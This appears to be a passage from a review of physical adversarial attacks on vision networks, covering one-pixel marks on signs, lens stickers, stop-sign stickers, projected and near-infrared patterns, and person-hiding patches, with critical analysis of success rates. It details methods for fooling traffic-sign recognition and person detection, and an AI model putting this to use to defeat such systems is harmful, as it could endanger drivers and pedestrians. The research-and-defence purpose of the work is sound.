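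The team first ran the attack on image files with three search methods. Differential evolution was the fastest. A brute-force search over pixel positions, using differential evolution to choose the colour, was the most successful and fooled the network on 26.0% of pictures.

For the physical test, the researchers started with 11 types of sign and evaluated ten adversarial examples from eight of those types. The network recognised the unaltered signs of all eight types correctly. The researchers photographed the signs indoors under controlled conditions, from straight ahead and at 45 degrees.

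| Viewing angle | Average confidence in the correct label, unaltered sign | Same, altered sign | Signs that fooled the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 81.9% | 71.0% | 2 of 10 |
| 45° | 71.8% | 62.5% | 3 of 10 |
| Both | 76.8% | 66.8% | 5 of 20 |

The overall success rate was 25%. This is the best available evidence that a one-pixel attack can sometimes work through a camera, but the sample is very small. The 20 results are not independent, because the same ten examples appear at both angles, and between three and five of those examples account for all the successes. Even if the results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%. Estimating a rate near 25% to within five percentage points would require about 290 independent trials.

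The higher success rate at 45 degrees reflects only one extra sign, so it does not show that a slanted view helps the attacker. It plausibly could, because moving the camera to 45 degrees lowered the network's confidence in the unaltered signs by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as the altered pixel did. When confidence in the correct label is already lower, a smaller change to the image is enough to change the label.

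### Does 25% match the digital result?

The physical success rate of 25% and the digital rate of 26.0% probably measure different things. The digital rate is the share of pictures for which the search found a working pixel. The physical test used ten "adversarial examples", which normally means pictures that had already fooled the network as digital files. If so, 25% is the share that still fooled the network after being photographed, and the destruction rate was 75%.

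An attacker who started with a random sign would have to succeed at both stages. Multiplying 26% by 25% gives 6.5%, or about one sign in 15. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different pictures and the physical test was very small, but it reflects the attacker's chances better than either percentage alone.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the attack survived because similar pictures share vulnerable regions. They found that the pixels most harmful to the correct label formed a cluster in a successful digital attack, while a failed one showed many small, scattered effects. If a cluster covers several pixels, a sticker that lands slightly off target could still work. This fits the earlier finding in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* that neighbouring pixels are often vulnerable too. However, both examples were digital files, and the team did not report moving the mark on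 a real sign to see how far the vulnerable region extended.

Another useful comparison would be a mark of the same size and colour placed at random. Su and colleagues found that random one-pixel edits fooled some networks surprisingly often. If random marks also fooled the network on two or three signs in ten, the careful search would have added little. The published results for the physical test do not include this comparison.

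The team describe the physical attack as a greater danger to sign recognition because it is inconspicuous and accessible, but their experiment does not establish either point. They leave to future work studies of whether people notice the marks, tests of multi-pixel attacks under changes in brightness and distance, and tests in real traffic and against commercial systems. Distance is the most serious omission, given the results of Lu and colleagues.

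Morshed and colleagues misattribute this experiment to Liu and colleagues in their main discussion, although their reference list has the correct names. They also wrongly attribute the fall in confidence of 9.2 to 10.9 percentage points to "environmental distortions such as lighting". In the original results, that fall is the difference between the unaltered and altered signs, photographed at the same angle.

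The review concludes that one-pixel attacks have limited practical feasibility because noise, compression and changes in light easily disrupt them. This is a reasonable inference from how cameras work, but it rests mainly on digital tests and general reasoning, since the attack had some success in the only physical experiment in the review.

### Is it still one pixel?

A sticker can cover dozens of sensor pixels and still be a one-pixel attack, because Su and colleagues count changed pixels in the array of numbers that the network receives. The attack meets their definition if the camera and software turn the sticker into a change in exactly one pixel of that array.

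Biton and colleagues found that most pixels change between shots even without an attack, so a photograph can almost never meet the one-pixel limit exactly. A strict count of changed pixels would give thousands for any sticker.

One way around this is to average many photographs with the sticker and many without it, then compare the averages. If the typical noise is 3 steps per value and varies independently between shots, averaging 100 shots reduces it to 0.3. The sticker probably caused any remaining difference of several steps in a network pixel. The camera and lighting would have to stay fixed, since even a small camera shift would change pixels along every edge.

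By this count, most stickers would alter more than one pixel, because they rarely line up with the pixel grid. If a sticker the size of one network pixel would change that pixel by 140 steps when aligned, shifting it a quarter of a pixel in both directions spreads the change over four network pixels, by about 79, 26, 26 and 9 steps. Most of the change still falls on one pixel, but the digital version of the attack would not allow the other three to change.

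The name "one-pixel attack" also fits less well when the camera moves closer and the same sticker covers several of the network's input pixels. Huang and colleagues can fairly call their test a physical one-pixel attack in the sense that a one-pixel search chose the mark. But its success rate is not directly comparable with digital rates, because the camera may have spread the mark over several pixels and changed its colour. The spread could help or hurt the attack, depending on how the network responds to the neighbouring pixels.

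### Translucent dots on the lens

An attacker who can touch the camera could avoid the alignment problem by putting the mark on the lens, where it appears in the same part of every picture. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter printed small coloured dots on a transparent sheet and attached it to a lens. They designed each pattern to make a ResNet-50 network give all objects of one type the same chosen wrong label.

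A solid dot on the lens is far out of focus, so the camera records it as a translucent blur. Li, Schmidt and Kolter modelled each pixel as a mixture:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × dot colour,

where α is the dot's opacity at that pixel. The opacity fades with the distance D from the centre of the dot:

α = α_max × exp(−(D²/r²)^β).

Here α_max is the opacity at the centre, r is the effective radius and β controls how sharply the edge fades. In one of their examples, α_max is 0.3, r is 40 pixels and β is 1. A black dot would then darken a value of 200 to 140 at its centre. Forty pixels from the centre, the opacity falls to 0.11, so the same value would drop only to about 178.

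The team fitted this model to real photographs before designing an attack. They photographed a scene with and without a printed dot, keeping the camera still, and adjusted the model so that its output matched the real picture as closely as possible. They repeated this for 50 dots. They also compared 50 printed colours with the colours the camera recorded and fitted a straight-line correction for red, green and blue. This let them limit the search to dots that the printer and camera could produce.

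The search resembles a one-pixel search with a much larger mark. For each dot, the program tried 45 by 45 positions and ten colours, or 20,250 combinations, and kept the best one. It cycled through the dots until the result stopped improving, then fine-tuned their positions. It scored each pattern on about 1,000 pictures of the same type of object, whereas a standard one-pixel search uses a single picture. The finished pattern therefore had to work for keyboards in general.

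For the physical test, Li and colleagues filmed everyday objects through stickers with six dots, from various angles and distances. Each video had 1,000 frames.

| Object and intended wrong label | Correct label | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as computer mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard as space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign as guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
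| Street sign as envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug as candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

On average, the network gave the intended wrong label in about 52% of frames and the correct one in 27%. The table has no results for the same objects through a clean lens, so the dots may not have caused some of the other errors. The intended labels are unlikely to be due to chance, because on standard test pictures without dots, the network labelled 0% of keyboards as mice and 0% of street signs as guitar picks.

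The percentages are less precise than they look, because 1,000 frames of one object are not 1,000 independent tests. On a varied set of keyboard pictures, a digital version of the six-dot attack produced the label "mouse" 36% of the time, compared with 54.8% in the video. For street signs, the attack produced the label "guitar pick" 34% of the time on the pictures and 60.5% in the video. The objects in the videos may have been easier to attack than most.

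The 49.6% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots, not from the videos. In the same test, the success rate was 27.9% with one dot, 32.0% with three, 34.2% with five and 38.2% with seven. The team used only six dots on the real stickers to keep them hard to notice.

### Why a lens dot cannot be one pixel

A single lens dot achieved a targeted success rate of 27.9% in the digital test, far above the 3% to 6% that Su and colleagues reached with one pixel on the original CIFAR-10 pictures. But a printed dot with a radius of 0.025 inches (0.64 mm) had an effective radius of about 40 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, so it covered about 5,000 pixels, or a tenth of the picture.

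Li and colleagues tried printing smaller dots, down to a radius of 0.011 inches, and found that below a certain size, the blur became fainter but no narrower. A lens collects light from each point in the scene across its whole opening, so a dot on the glass blocks a little of the light from many points at once. The dot's size mainly determines how much light it blocks, while the lens opening limits how narrow the blur can get. If the blur's opacity is proportional to the dot's area, shrinking the radius from 0.025 to 0.011 inches reduces the opacity to about a fifth.

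This rules out a one-pixel attack with a mark on an ordinary lens, at least while the scene is in focus. A mark on the lens stays in place in the image but is wide and faint, while a sticker on the object can be small and strong but moves across the pixel grid. When the team let a program choose any opacity, colour and size, the program found a digital pattern that made the classifier label street signs as projectors 83% of the time. That pattern was too opaque to escape notice and used colours that a transparent sticker could not reproduce.

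### Small marks on skin

Skin imaging avoids some of the difficulties of both approaches. Doctors usually hold a dermatoscope, a magnifier that often has its own light, against or close to the skin. Distance and lighting therefore vary much less than on a road, and a small mark on the skin stays in focus.

Morshed and colleagues list a digital experiment by Tsai and Lin (2024) that used differential evolution on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion pictures available at 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 pixels. The resolution would matter greatly to someone trying to copy such an attack with a pen. If the picture shows skin 2 cm wide, one pixel of the smaller version is 0.7 mm wide, about the size of a dot from a ballpoint pen. In the larger version, one pixel is 0.09 mm wide, so the same dot covers about 50 pixels.

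Alignment would remain a problem even if the distance were fixed. At the higher resolution, moving the instrument by 0.05 mm shifts the mark by about half a network pixel, and a doctor could hardly position the instrument that precisely twice.

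## Physical attacks designed to survive the camera

The attacks that work most reliably through a camera change far more than one pixel. Their designers accept a mark that covers part or all of an object and is often plainly visible, because a large mark keeps most of its effect after blur, noise, resizing and a shift of a few pixels. They also look for a pattern that works on average over many pictures of the object, not just one.

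### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the usual way of doing this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Let x be the original picture, e the perturbation, f the network and w the wrong label that the attacker wants. T is a collection of transformations, such as rotations, changes in brightness and added noise. The designer has to

minimise E[loss(f(t(x + e)), w)], with t drawn at random from T.

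The loss is small when the network gives w a high probability, and E is the average over the random draws. A program cannot try every transformation, so at each step it draws a few and adjusts e to lower their average loss.

For example, suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95 from straight ahead but only 0.10 and 0.05 from two oblique angles, while pattern B gives it 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 from the same views. A search that used only the frontal picture would choose A. A search that used the average over all three views would choose B, which averages 0.55 compared with 0.37 for A.

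The method's best-known result is a 3D-printed toy turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most viewpoints. The team designed the turtle's whole surface pattern on a computer model so they could simulate many viewpoints, then printed it in colour.

A one-pixel search could also average over transformations, but few candidate pixels would score well. If the transformations include shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, the mark can land on any of 121 pixels, and it would score well only if the network were vulnerable at a large share of them.

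### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered full-size road signs instead of printing new objects. They attacked two classifiers that they had trained themselves and whose workings they knew fully. One recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and was 95.7% accurate.

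The team thought that simulated transformations might miss some physical effects. They therefore photographed real signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and added simulated crops and changes in brightness to these photographs. Their program then had to

minimise λ‖M · e‖ + NPS + E[loss(f(xᵢ + Aᵢ(M · e)), w)].

M is the mask, a grid with 1s where the sticker may go and 0s elsewhere, so the attack cannot change the background. The first term penalises large changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the average loss over the photographs xᵢ, where Aᵢ turns and stretches the sticker to match the sign in xᵢ.

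To place the mask, the team first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes. They then put sticker shapes where the changes had gathered and ran the search again. Like a one-pixel search, the first stage looks for the most sensitive spots, but the second enlarges those spots into marks that a camera can record.

NPS is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had devised for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. For each colour c in the sticker, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours p that a printer can produce, and it adds up the results:

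NPS = Σ꜀ Πₚ |c − p|.

The product is zero when c exactly matches a printable colour, so minimising the score moves the design towards printable colours. The stop-sign stickers were black and white.

In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. In the driving test, they filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car moving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), starting about 250 feet (76 m) away and stopping once the car had passed the sign. They then classified every tenth frame.

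| Change to the sign | Classifier | Intended label | Stationary photographs | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over a whole stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | Not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
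| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | American | Stop | 11 of 15 | Not tested |

Both classifiers are small by present standards, but the result was a large advance over photographing printed pictures from straight ahead. The American classifier labelled the unaltered signs correctly in every photograph and frame, so the stickers caused the errors. However, the range of views was narrower than "5 to 40 feet" suggests. The tests included angles above 15 degrees only at 5 and 10 feet, and beyond 20 feet the camera always directly faced the sign. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all within 10 feet, so a closer view did not necessarily help the attack.

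The researchers also cropped the sign from each picture by hand to match the pictures they had used to design the attack. When they used looser, partly random crops with the abstract-art stickers, the targeted success rate fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one, though the classifiers still mislabeled the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The success rate of an attack that depended on one exact pixel would probably fall much further, since the crop also sets the position of the pixel grid.

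The method also worked on household objects. One sticker on a microwave made the Inception v3 network label it a phone in 9 of 10 photographs. A sticker on a coffee mug made the network label it a cash machine in 10 of 14.

### The dispute over detectors

A car's software has to find a sign in an uncropped image before it can read it. Lu and colleagues, who had already questioned whether printed perturbations mattered for driving, ran the altered stop signs through two standard object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Both detectors still recognised the signs reliably, according to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019).

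Wu and colleagues explain why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier. The detector scores hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes that might contain the object and keeps the one with the highest score. If an attack suppresses only that box, the detector keeps another, so the attack has to suppress all of them at once to hide the object.

Researchers soon designed attacks on object detectors. By the end of 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had extended their method to a YOLO detector, which removed the need for cropping. In 2018 Chen and colleagues published ShapeShifter, which used altered stop signs to attack Faster R-CNN. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé followed in 2019 with a printed patch that hid people from YOLOv2.

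Lu and colleagues were right about the stickers they tested, which were optimised to fool classifiers. The later attacks showed that patterns optimised against detectors can still fool them.

### Paper dolls and the loss between file and photograph

Wu and colleagues designed patches to hide people from several detectors, then studied why the patches worked less well in the physical world than in digital tests. They scored detectors by average precision, a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. In digital tests, their best patch for YOLOv2 cut its score for people from 63.6 to 10.7. A plain grey patch cut it only to 48.0, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

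The team printed the patches as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 places, at two distances and two heights. The patches still worked, but less well than in digital images. Turning the YOLOv2 poster upside down made it much less effective, which again suggests that the effect depends on the specific pattern. On sweatshirts, the YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about 50% of photographs, but did much worse against most other detectors.

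To find the cause of the loss, the researchers made "paper dolls". They printed 20 photographs of people, laid small printed patches on them and photographed the result. They suspected three causes:

- The camera might alter the pattern through pixelation and compression.
- In the digital tests, artefacts at the edges of the pasted patch might have helped the attack.
- A large poster might look different from the digital original.

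The paper dolls fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters did. Since small paper prints seemed faithful to the originals, the team concluded that most of the loss came from pixelation, camera processing and compression during imaging.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Using dolls removed the effects of large-format printing, outdoor light and a real person's movement, and most of the loss remained. But the test did not separate the effects of printing from those of photography, and the team judged the quality of the prints instead of measuring it. The test also does not rule out the edge artefacts as a cause, because a paper patch has different edges from a pasted one.

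### Attacks that work through only one camera

Phan and colleagues photographed a monitor instead of printed images. They also had the unusual goal of fooling a classifier through one lens without changing its output through another.

Camera makers rarely publish how their processors work, so the team trained a neural network for each lens to imitate the whole path from the screen to the finished picture. The attack then searched for a pattern that produced the wrong label through the chosen lens's network and kept the original probabilities through the other. It could change each value on the screen by up to 20 out of 255.

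The two cameras used the same processor and the same classifier, and the pictures came from ImageNet. Patterns designed for a commercial Fujinon lens produced the intended label 90.7% of the time through that lens, but caused errors in only 4.5% of pictures through a simple three-element lens. For patterns designed for the three-element lens, the corresponding figures were 91.5% and 5.2%. The researchers found that the patterns exploited differences in how the lenses pass fine detail.

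In a separate experiment, they compared image processors by adding the perturbation to the raw sensor data after capture, so this was not a physical attack. Patterns designed for one of two commercial chips succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on that chip, but caused errors in less than 5% of pictures processed by the other.

In that experiment, when the team did not try to make the attacks fail on the other chip, only 28% to 34% of the attacks on one chip also worked on the other. This result matters more to an attacker who does not know which camera is in use. It also means that two laboratories could run the same classifier on the same altered scene with different cameras and correctly report opposite results.

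Camera processing can also help an attacker. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier trained to resist perturbations and succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with a published rate of 26.6%. The camera's processor had amplified the perturbation beyond the strength the training was meant to withstand.

These patterns changed the whole picture, so the search had tens of thousands of values it could adjust to suit a particular lens, whereas a one-pixel attack has five. A one-pixel attack could still work through one camera and fail through another, but its designer could do little to tailor it to either.

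### A patch for many cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues tried to design a patch that hides a person from a detector whichever camera takes the picture. They argue that earlier attacks were unstable and hard to reproduce partly because their designers had ignored the camera.

They also trained a network to imitate an image processor, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. In each round, the search adjusts the patch to hide the person and adjusts the processor's settings to make the person visible again. After many rounds, the patch has to work even with unfavourable settings.

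For the physical test, one person carried a printed patch while another stood nearby without one. The team took 20 photographs of each patch with each of six cameras and ran them through YOLOv5, the detector they had used to design the patches. The table gives the share of photographs in which the detector missed the person with the patch.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
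|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| New patch, no camera model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| New patch, random camera settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| New patch, unfavourable camera settings | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The four rows average 18%, 70%, 68% and 96%. The version with no camera model already achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over the 2019 patch, so that part must have come from other changes. Simulating random cameras added nothing on average. The remaining gain appeared only when the search looked for the settings that hurt the patch most.

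With 20 photographs per camera, each one changes that camera's success rate by five percentage points, and all of them show much the same scene. The difference between 70% and 96% is still too large and consistent to be luck. JPEG compression hardly weakened the final patch, which worked in 93% of photographs. Retraining the detector on pictures with such patches reduced the patch's success rate to zero.

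### Searching for the pattern in the scene itself

Biton and colleagues optimize a projected pattern using real photographs, without simulating the printer or the camera. A projector casts the pattern onto an object, a camera photographs the object, and a program uses the detector's response to improve the pattern for the next projection. The search therefore includes the effects of the surface, the light and the camera on the pattern.

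The researchers first measured how much effectiveness ordinary patches lose when printed. On five objects, patches designed on a computer reduced two detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when pasted in digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed. A later experiment compared how well printed and projected patches worked against YOLOv3. The last column of the table gives the higher of the scores from a stereo camera's two lenses.

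| Object | Confidence with printed patch | With projected patch, one lens | With projected patch, higher of two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Toy car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The projected patches were much stronger, but the last column suggests that even the small change in viewpoint between two lenses can weaken them. The objects were also small and close to the camera. The stop sign was 30 cm wide, the car was 33 cm long, and the camera was between 0.5 and 1.5 m away.

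The researchers varied the projector, room light, distance and angle in 81 runs with the toy car. The median fall in confidence was under 1% at 0.5 m and 77% at 1.5 m. This trend can't be extrapolated to longer distances, because beyond 1.5 m the detector missed the car even without a projection, and at 1.5 m it was probably already close to failing. The effect also depended on surface colour, as the projected pattern prevented detection of white, light grey and yellow cups but cut confidence by only 45% on a blue one.

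Outdoors, the detector's confidence in a parked car fell from 0.95 to 0, and its confidence in a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39. Each result comes from a single demonstration, and the scores fluctuated during the search because the scene kept changing.

None of the experiments compared the patterns with a plain patch of light of the same brightness. Glare may therefore explain part of the effect, especially because the projector lit more of the scene than the patch itself. The projected attacks changed the picture about four times as much as the printed ones, measured by L2 norm. The method also needs a clear line of sight and a stationary object, and a bright pattern on a car may attract attention.

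A one-pixel search could use the same loop with a small spot of light. But the standard search tests up to 40,000 candidates, and each would need its own photograph. At one photograph per second, a full search would take about 11 hours, during which daylight and shadows would change.

### Infrared light on road signs

A projected pattern is harder to notice if it uses near-infrared light, which camera sensors detect but people cannot see. Many car cameras have no filter to block this light. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues presented such an attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. An infrared lamp shines through a patterned film onto a road sign and shifts the colours the camera records, except where the pattern blocks the light.

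The team could not project single pixels precisely enough, so they built their patterns from square blocks, which they call "manypixels". In the physical tests, each block covered 14 by 14 pixels (196 in total) of a 224 by 224 image.

Larger blocks can help even without a camera. In a digital test on 32-by-32-pixel signs, the researchers changed the same total area with blocks of different widths. The average success rate was 83.3% with single pixels, 88.4% with blocks two pixels wide and 75.5% with blocks four pixels wide. Even the sparsest pattern in this test changed 64 pixels.

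Zimmer and colleagues prepared the patterns for real use by applying expectation over transformation, with changes in perspective, distance and brightness, motion blur, and shifts of up to five pixels. If a square block 14 pixels wide shifts five pixels both horizontally and vertically, it still covers 41% of its intended area, while a single pixel shifted that far covers none of it.

The search uses the classifier's probabilities for up to 2,500 trial patterns but doesn't need access to its internals. The team tested ten patterns for each of five goals. The table shows the share of the ten patterns that worked in the stationary tests and, for the driving tests, the share of video frames in which the attack worked, filmed from up to 30 m away.

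| Goal | Indoors | Outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a speed limit as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Read a speed limit as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Read a stop sign as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Read a sign as any other sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Miss the sign altogether | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

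These results are among the best for a physical attack on sign recognition, and they hold for a moving camera. Nine of ten patterns also worked on a second camera. In digital tests, patterns made for one classifier fooled classifiers with different designs 56% to 77% of the time, so an attacker might prepare them on a substitute for the target classifier.

Bright light is the main obstacle to the attack. The stationary tests took place at about 1,000 lux, while full daylight is usually above 10,000. In simulations, the success rate for lowering a speed limit fell from 96% in near-darkness to 5% at 5,000 lux. The attack is therefore mostly a danger at night, at dusk or in deep shade. It also fails if the camera filters out infrared light. The team tested publicly available networks, not a car maker's own system.

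A small median filter removes an isolated pixel almost completely, but it reduced this attack's digital success rate only from 95% to 62%. Counting the separate shapes visible on the sign worked better, because the blocks add many edges that real signs lack. With this check, the attack succeeded in about 2% of stationary pictures and 25% of those from a moving car.

### Printed decals seen from the air

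In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera studied roof decals meant to hide vehicles from a drone's software. They limited the search for designs to colours that a particular printer can reproduce, sizes that fit on the roof, and detail coarse enough to be visible from the air.

They calculated the limit on detail from the number of dots in the design that fall within one pixel of the drone's picture:

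dots per pixel = dots across the decal × ground width of a pixel / width of the decal.

A decal 2 m wide with 256 dots across is only about 36 pixels wide in a picture where each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground. Each pixel therefore blends about 7 dots in each direction (256 × 0.056 / 2).

The researchers also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones, so it is risky to assume, as the paper-doll argument did, that a print is faithful. But this loss did not always weaken the attack when the search accounted for it. In three runs with each set of colours, attacks using the measured printer colours worked better than attacks using an idealised set against three of six networks that outline objects in a picture. They worked worse against two of four detectors and against a network that finds objects from a written description.

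Most of these attacks were weak. The researchers compared each optimised decal with an ordinary decal of the same size, because any object on a roof can cause a network to make errors. Against the four detectors, optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate. Against SegFormer-B0, one of the networks used to design the decal, the optimised decal succeeded 12.7% of the time and the ordinary one 0.1%. But a plain grey square succeeded 8.2% of the time, so most of the optimised decal's success may not depend on its pattern.

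Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much weaker an attack becomes when one pattern has to work everywhere. When they optimised a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated aerial pictures, SegFormer-B0 failed on all 24. With a single printable decal for every vehicle and view, it failed on 42% of them. One-pixel searches usually fit the edit to a single picture too, so their success rates include the same advantage.

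No attack succeeded in a physical test with printed decals on model cars. The researchers put the upper limit of the true success rate at 13.3%, which matches the 95% confidence limit for no successes in 21 trials. If the true rate were 12.1%, as in simulation, 21 trials would still produce no successes about 7% of the time, so the test cannot show that the decals work less well in reality than in simulation. However, the researchers cite two earlier studies of overhead detectors that found physical attacks much harder than digital ones.

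### Distance from one pixel

The next table compares these attacks with the one-pixel test on real traffic signs by Huang and colleagues. Pixel counts refer to the picture the network receives, except for the decal, where they refer to the drone's picture. The camera-agnostic patch is a fifth as wide as the person is tall, and its count assumes a person 400 pixels tall. The success rates come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks.

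| Attack | Area changed | Visibility to people | What the attacker knows | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel mark on a sign, Huang and colleagues | About 1 pixel by design | Small mark, not tested for noticeability | The network's probabilities | 5 of 20 photographs |
| Stop-sign stickers, Eykholt and colleagues | Several stickers of many pixels each | Obvious, but resembles graffiti or art | Everything about the classifier | 67–100% stationary, 85–88% from a car |
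| Sweatshirt, Wu and colleagues | Much of the upper body | Obvious | Everything about the detector | About 50% |
| Lens-specific pattern, Phan and colleagues | All 50,176 pixels | Faint | The classifier, and examples of the camera's output | About 91% |
| Camera-agnostic patch, Wei and colleagues | About 6,400 pixels | Obvious | The detector, but not the camera | 90–100% |
| Projected patch, Biton and colleagues | About a ninth of a small stop sign | Obvious while the projector is on | The detector's responses to live pictures | Outdoors, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0 for a car and 0.39 for a sign |
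| Infrared pattern, Zimmer and colleagues | Blocks of 196 pixels, with a colour shift over the rest of the sign | Invisible | The classifier's probabilities | 80–100% outdoors, 80–99% from a car |
| Roof decal, Shrestha and colleagues | About 1,300 pixels | Obvious | Everything about two of the networks | 12.7% in simulation against one network, none in the physical test |

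## Independent reproductions and stress tests

Most published success rates for physical attacks come from the teams that designed the attacks. When other researchers rebuild an attack, or test it under conditions its designers did not choose, it often works less well, and one attack failed completely. These tests used patches and printed patterns many pixels wide. Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the one-pixel test on real traffic signs.

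### Rebuilding the GRAPHITE patch

Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt GRAPHITE, a method by Feng and colleagues for designing patches that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. They considered it the most advanced method that had adequate documentation and public code.

1. The program starts with a mask that typically covers the whole picture.
2. It optimises a patch inside the mask over 100 simulated transformations, in up to 200 rounds.
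3. Once the patch works under at least 80% of the transformations, the program cuts away the parts of the mask that matter least and designs a new patch.
4. When a smaller patch no longer works, the program keeps the last one that did.

A patch's robustness is the share of transformations under which it produces the wanted label. Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version of the program and ran it on ten types of sign, using the original team's pictures and network design. Their altered pictures differed from those the original code produced by about 3 steps out of 255 on average.

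| Version | Average robustness |
|---|---|
| Original code, as published | 77.53% |
| Own code, same transformations | 75.37% |
| Own code, no transformations | 68.44% |
| Own code, different transformations | 54.97% |

The second row is a successful reproduction. The last row led them to suspect that the attack overfits, meaning it suits the distortions in its default settings better than distortions in general. Their paper is unclear about whether the new transformations replaced the old ones when they designed the patches, tested them, or both.

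In a second simulated experiment, average robustness started at 0.70. Darkening the pictures lowered it to 0.54, brightening them to 0.35 and changing the perspective to 0.23. Combining a slight rotation of the patch and a shift in its hue with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.07. Results also varied greatly with the sign and the target label. The standard deviation before any of these changes was 0.34, so some patches were already weak.

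The two researchers then printed patches on ordinary A4 paper and stuck them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Slightly changing the camera's angle and direction could determine whether the attack worked. Changes in lighting mattered less than in the simulation, possibly because automatic exposure adjustment cancels part of the change. The researchers describe this test as qualitative and give example photographs instead of a success rate.

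The researchers reproducing GRAPHITE spent much of their effort filling gaps in the paper, which left out the number of iterations, the step size and some of the settings for trimming the patch. They found these only in the code. They also had to fix faults in the code, and they think these faults cast doubt on some of the published results. They had further trouble printing the patches and placing them accurately.

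Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that a team with expertise in AI and security, but limited time, could not set up a stable process for making robust physical patches even in a laboratory. Attacking signs on real roads would therefore take significant resources and knowledge. This evidence covers one attack and one team, and the effort falls once somebody publishes working code, as they did.

### Real and simulated lighting

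In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) compared printed patches with digital copies in a single indoor scene containing a picture of a person and a few everyday objects, such as a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. They tested a "global" patch, which can suppress detections of objects it does not touch, and a "local" patch, which has to overlap the object it hides.

Changes in viewpoint affected the printed and digital versions of the global patch in similar ways, although the digital version was stronger. Both still worked when rotated up to about 40° around two axes but failed beyond 20° around the third.

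Lighting had much less predictable effects. The team fixed the camera's exposure so that strong light could overexpose the picture. The digital global patch worked equally well at every brightness, while the printed one stopped working once bright areas lost their detail. The local patch gave opposite results for different objects. When the light rose from 6 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence in the tennis racket rose from 0 to 0.71, but its confidence in the person fell from 0.54 to 0.01. Even the brightest setting was far dimmer than daylight.

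The researchers also coloured the scene with a lamp and trained a small neural network to find the digital colour changes that best imitated the lamp's effect. In one comparison, the detector's average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the simulation made the attack look much stronger than it was. The 64% discrepancy in the paper's abstract comes from this comparison. The figure is rough because the team had only 28 pictures for training and checking the imitation. Digital recolouring also made the detector's performance fluctuate, which real coloured light did not, so the patch may not account for the whole gap.

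Patch size had a clearer effect. A local patch 4 cm wide left the detector's confidence in the person at 0.68, compared with 0.70 without a patch. A 7 cm patch reduced it to 0.17 and an 11 cm patch to 0. To make sure the patches were not simply covering the objects, Schack and colleagues repeated the test with random noise. They accepted a result only if the noise left confidence at least 0.3 higher than the patch did.

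### Reliable attacks on traffic signs

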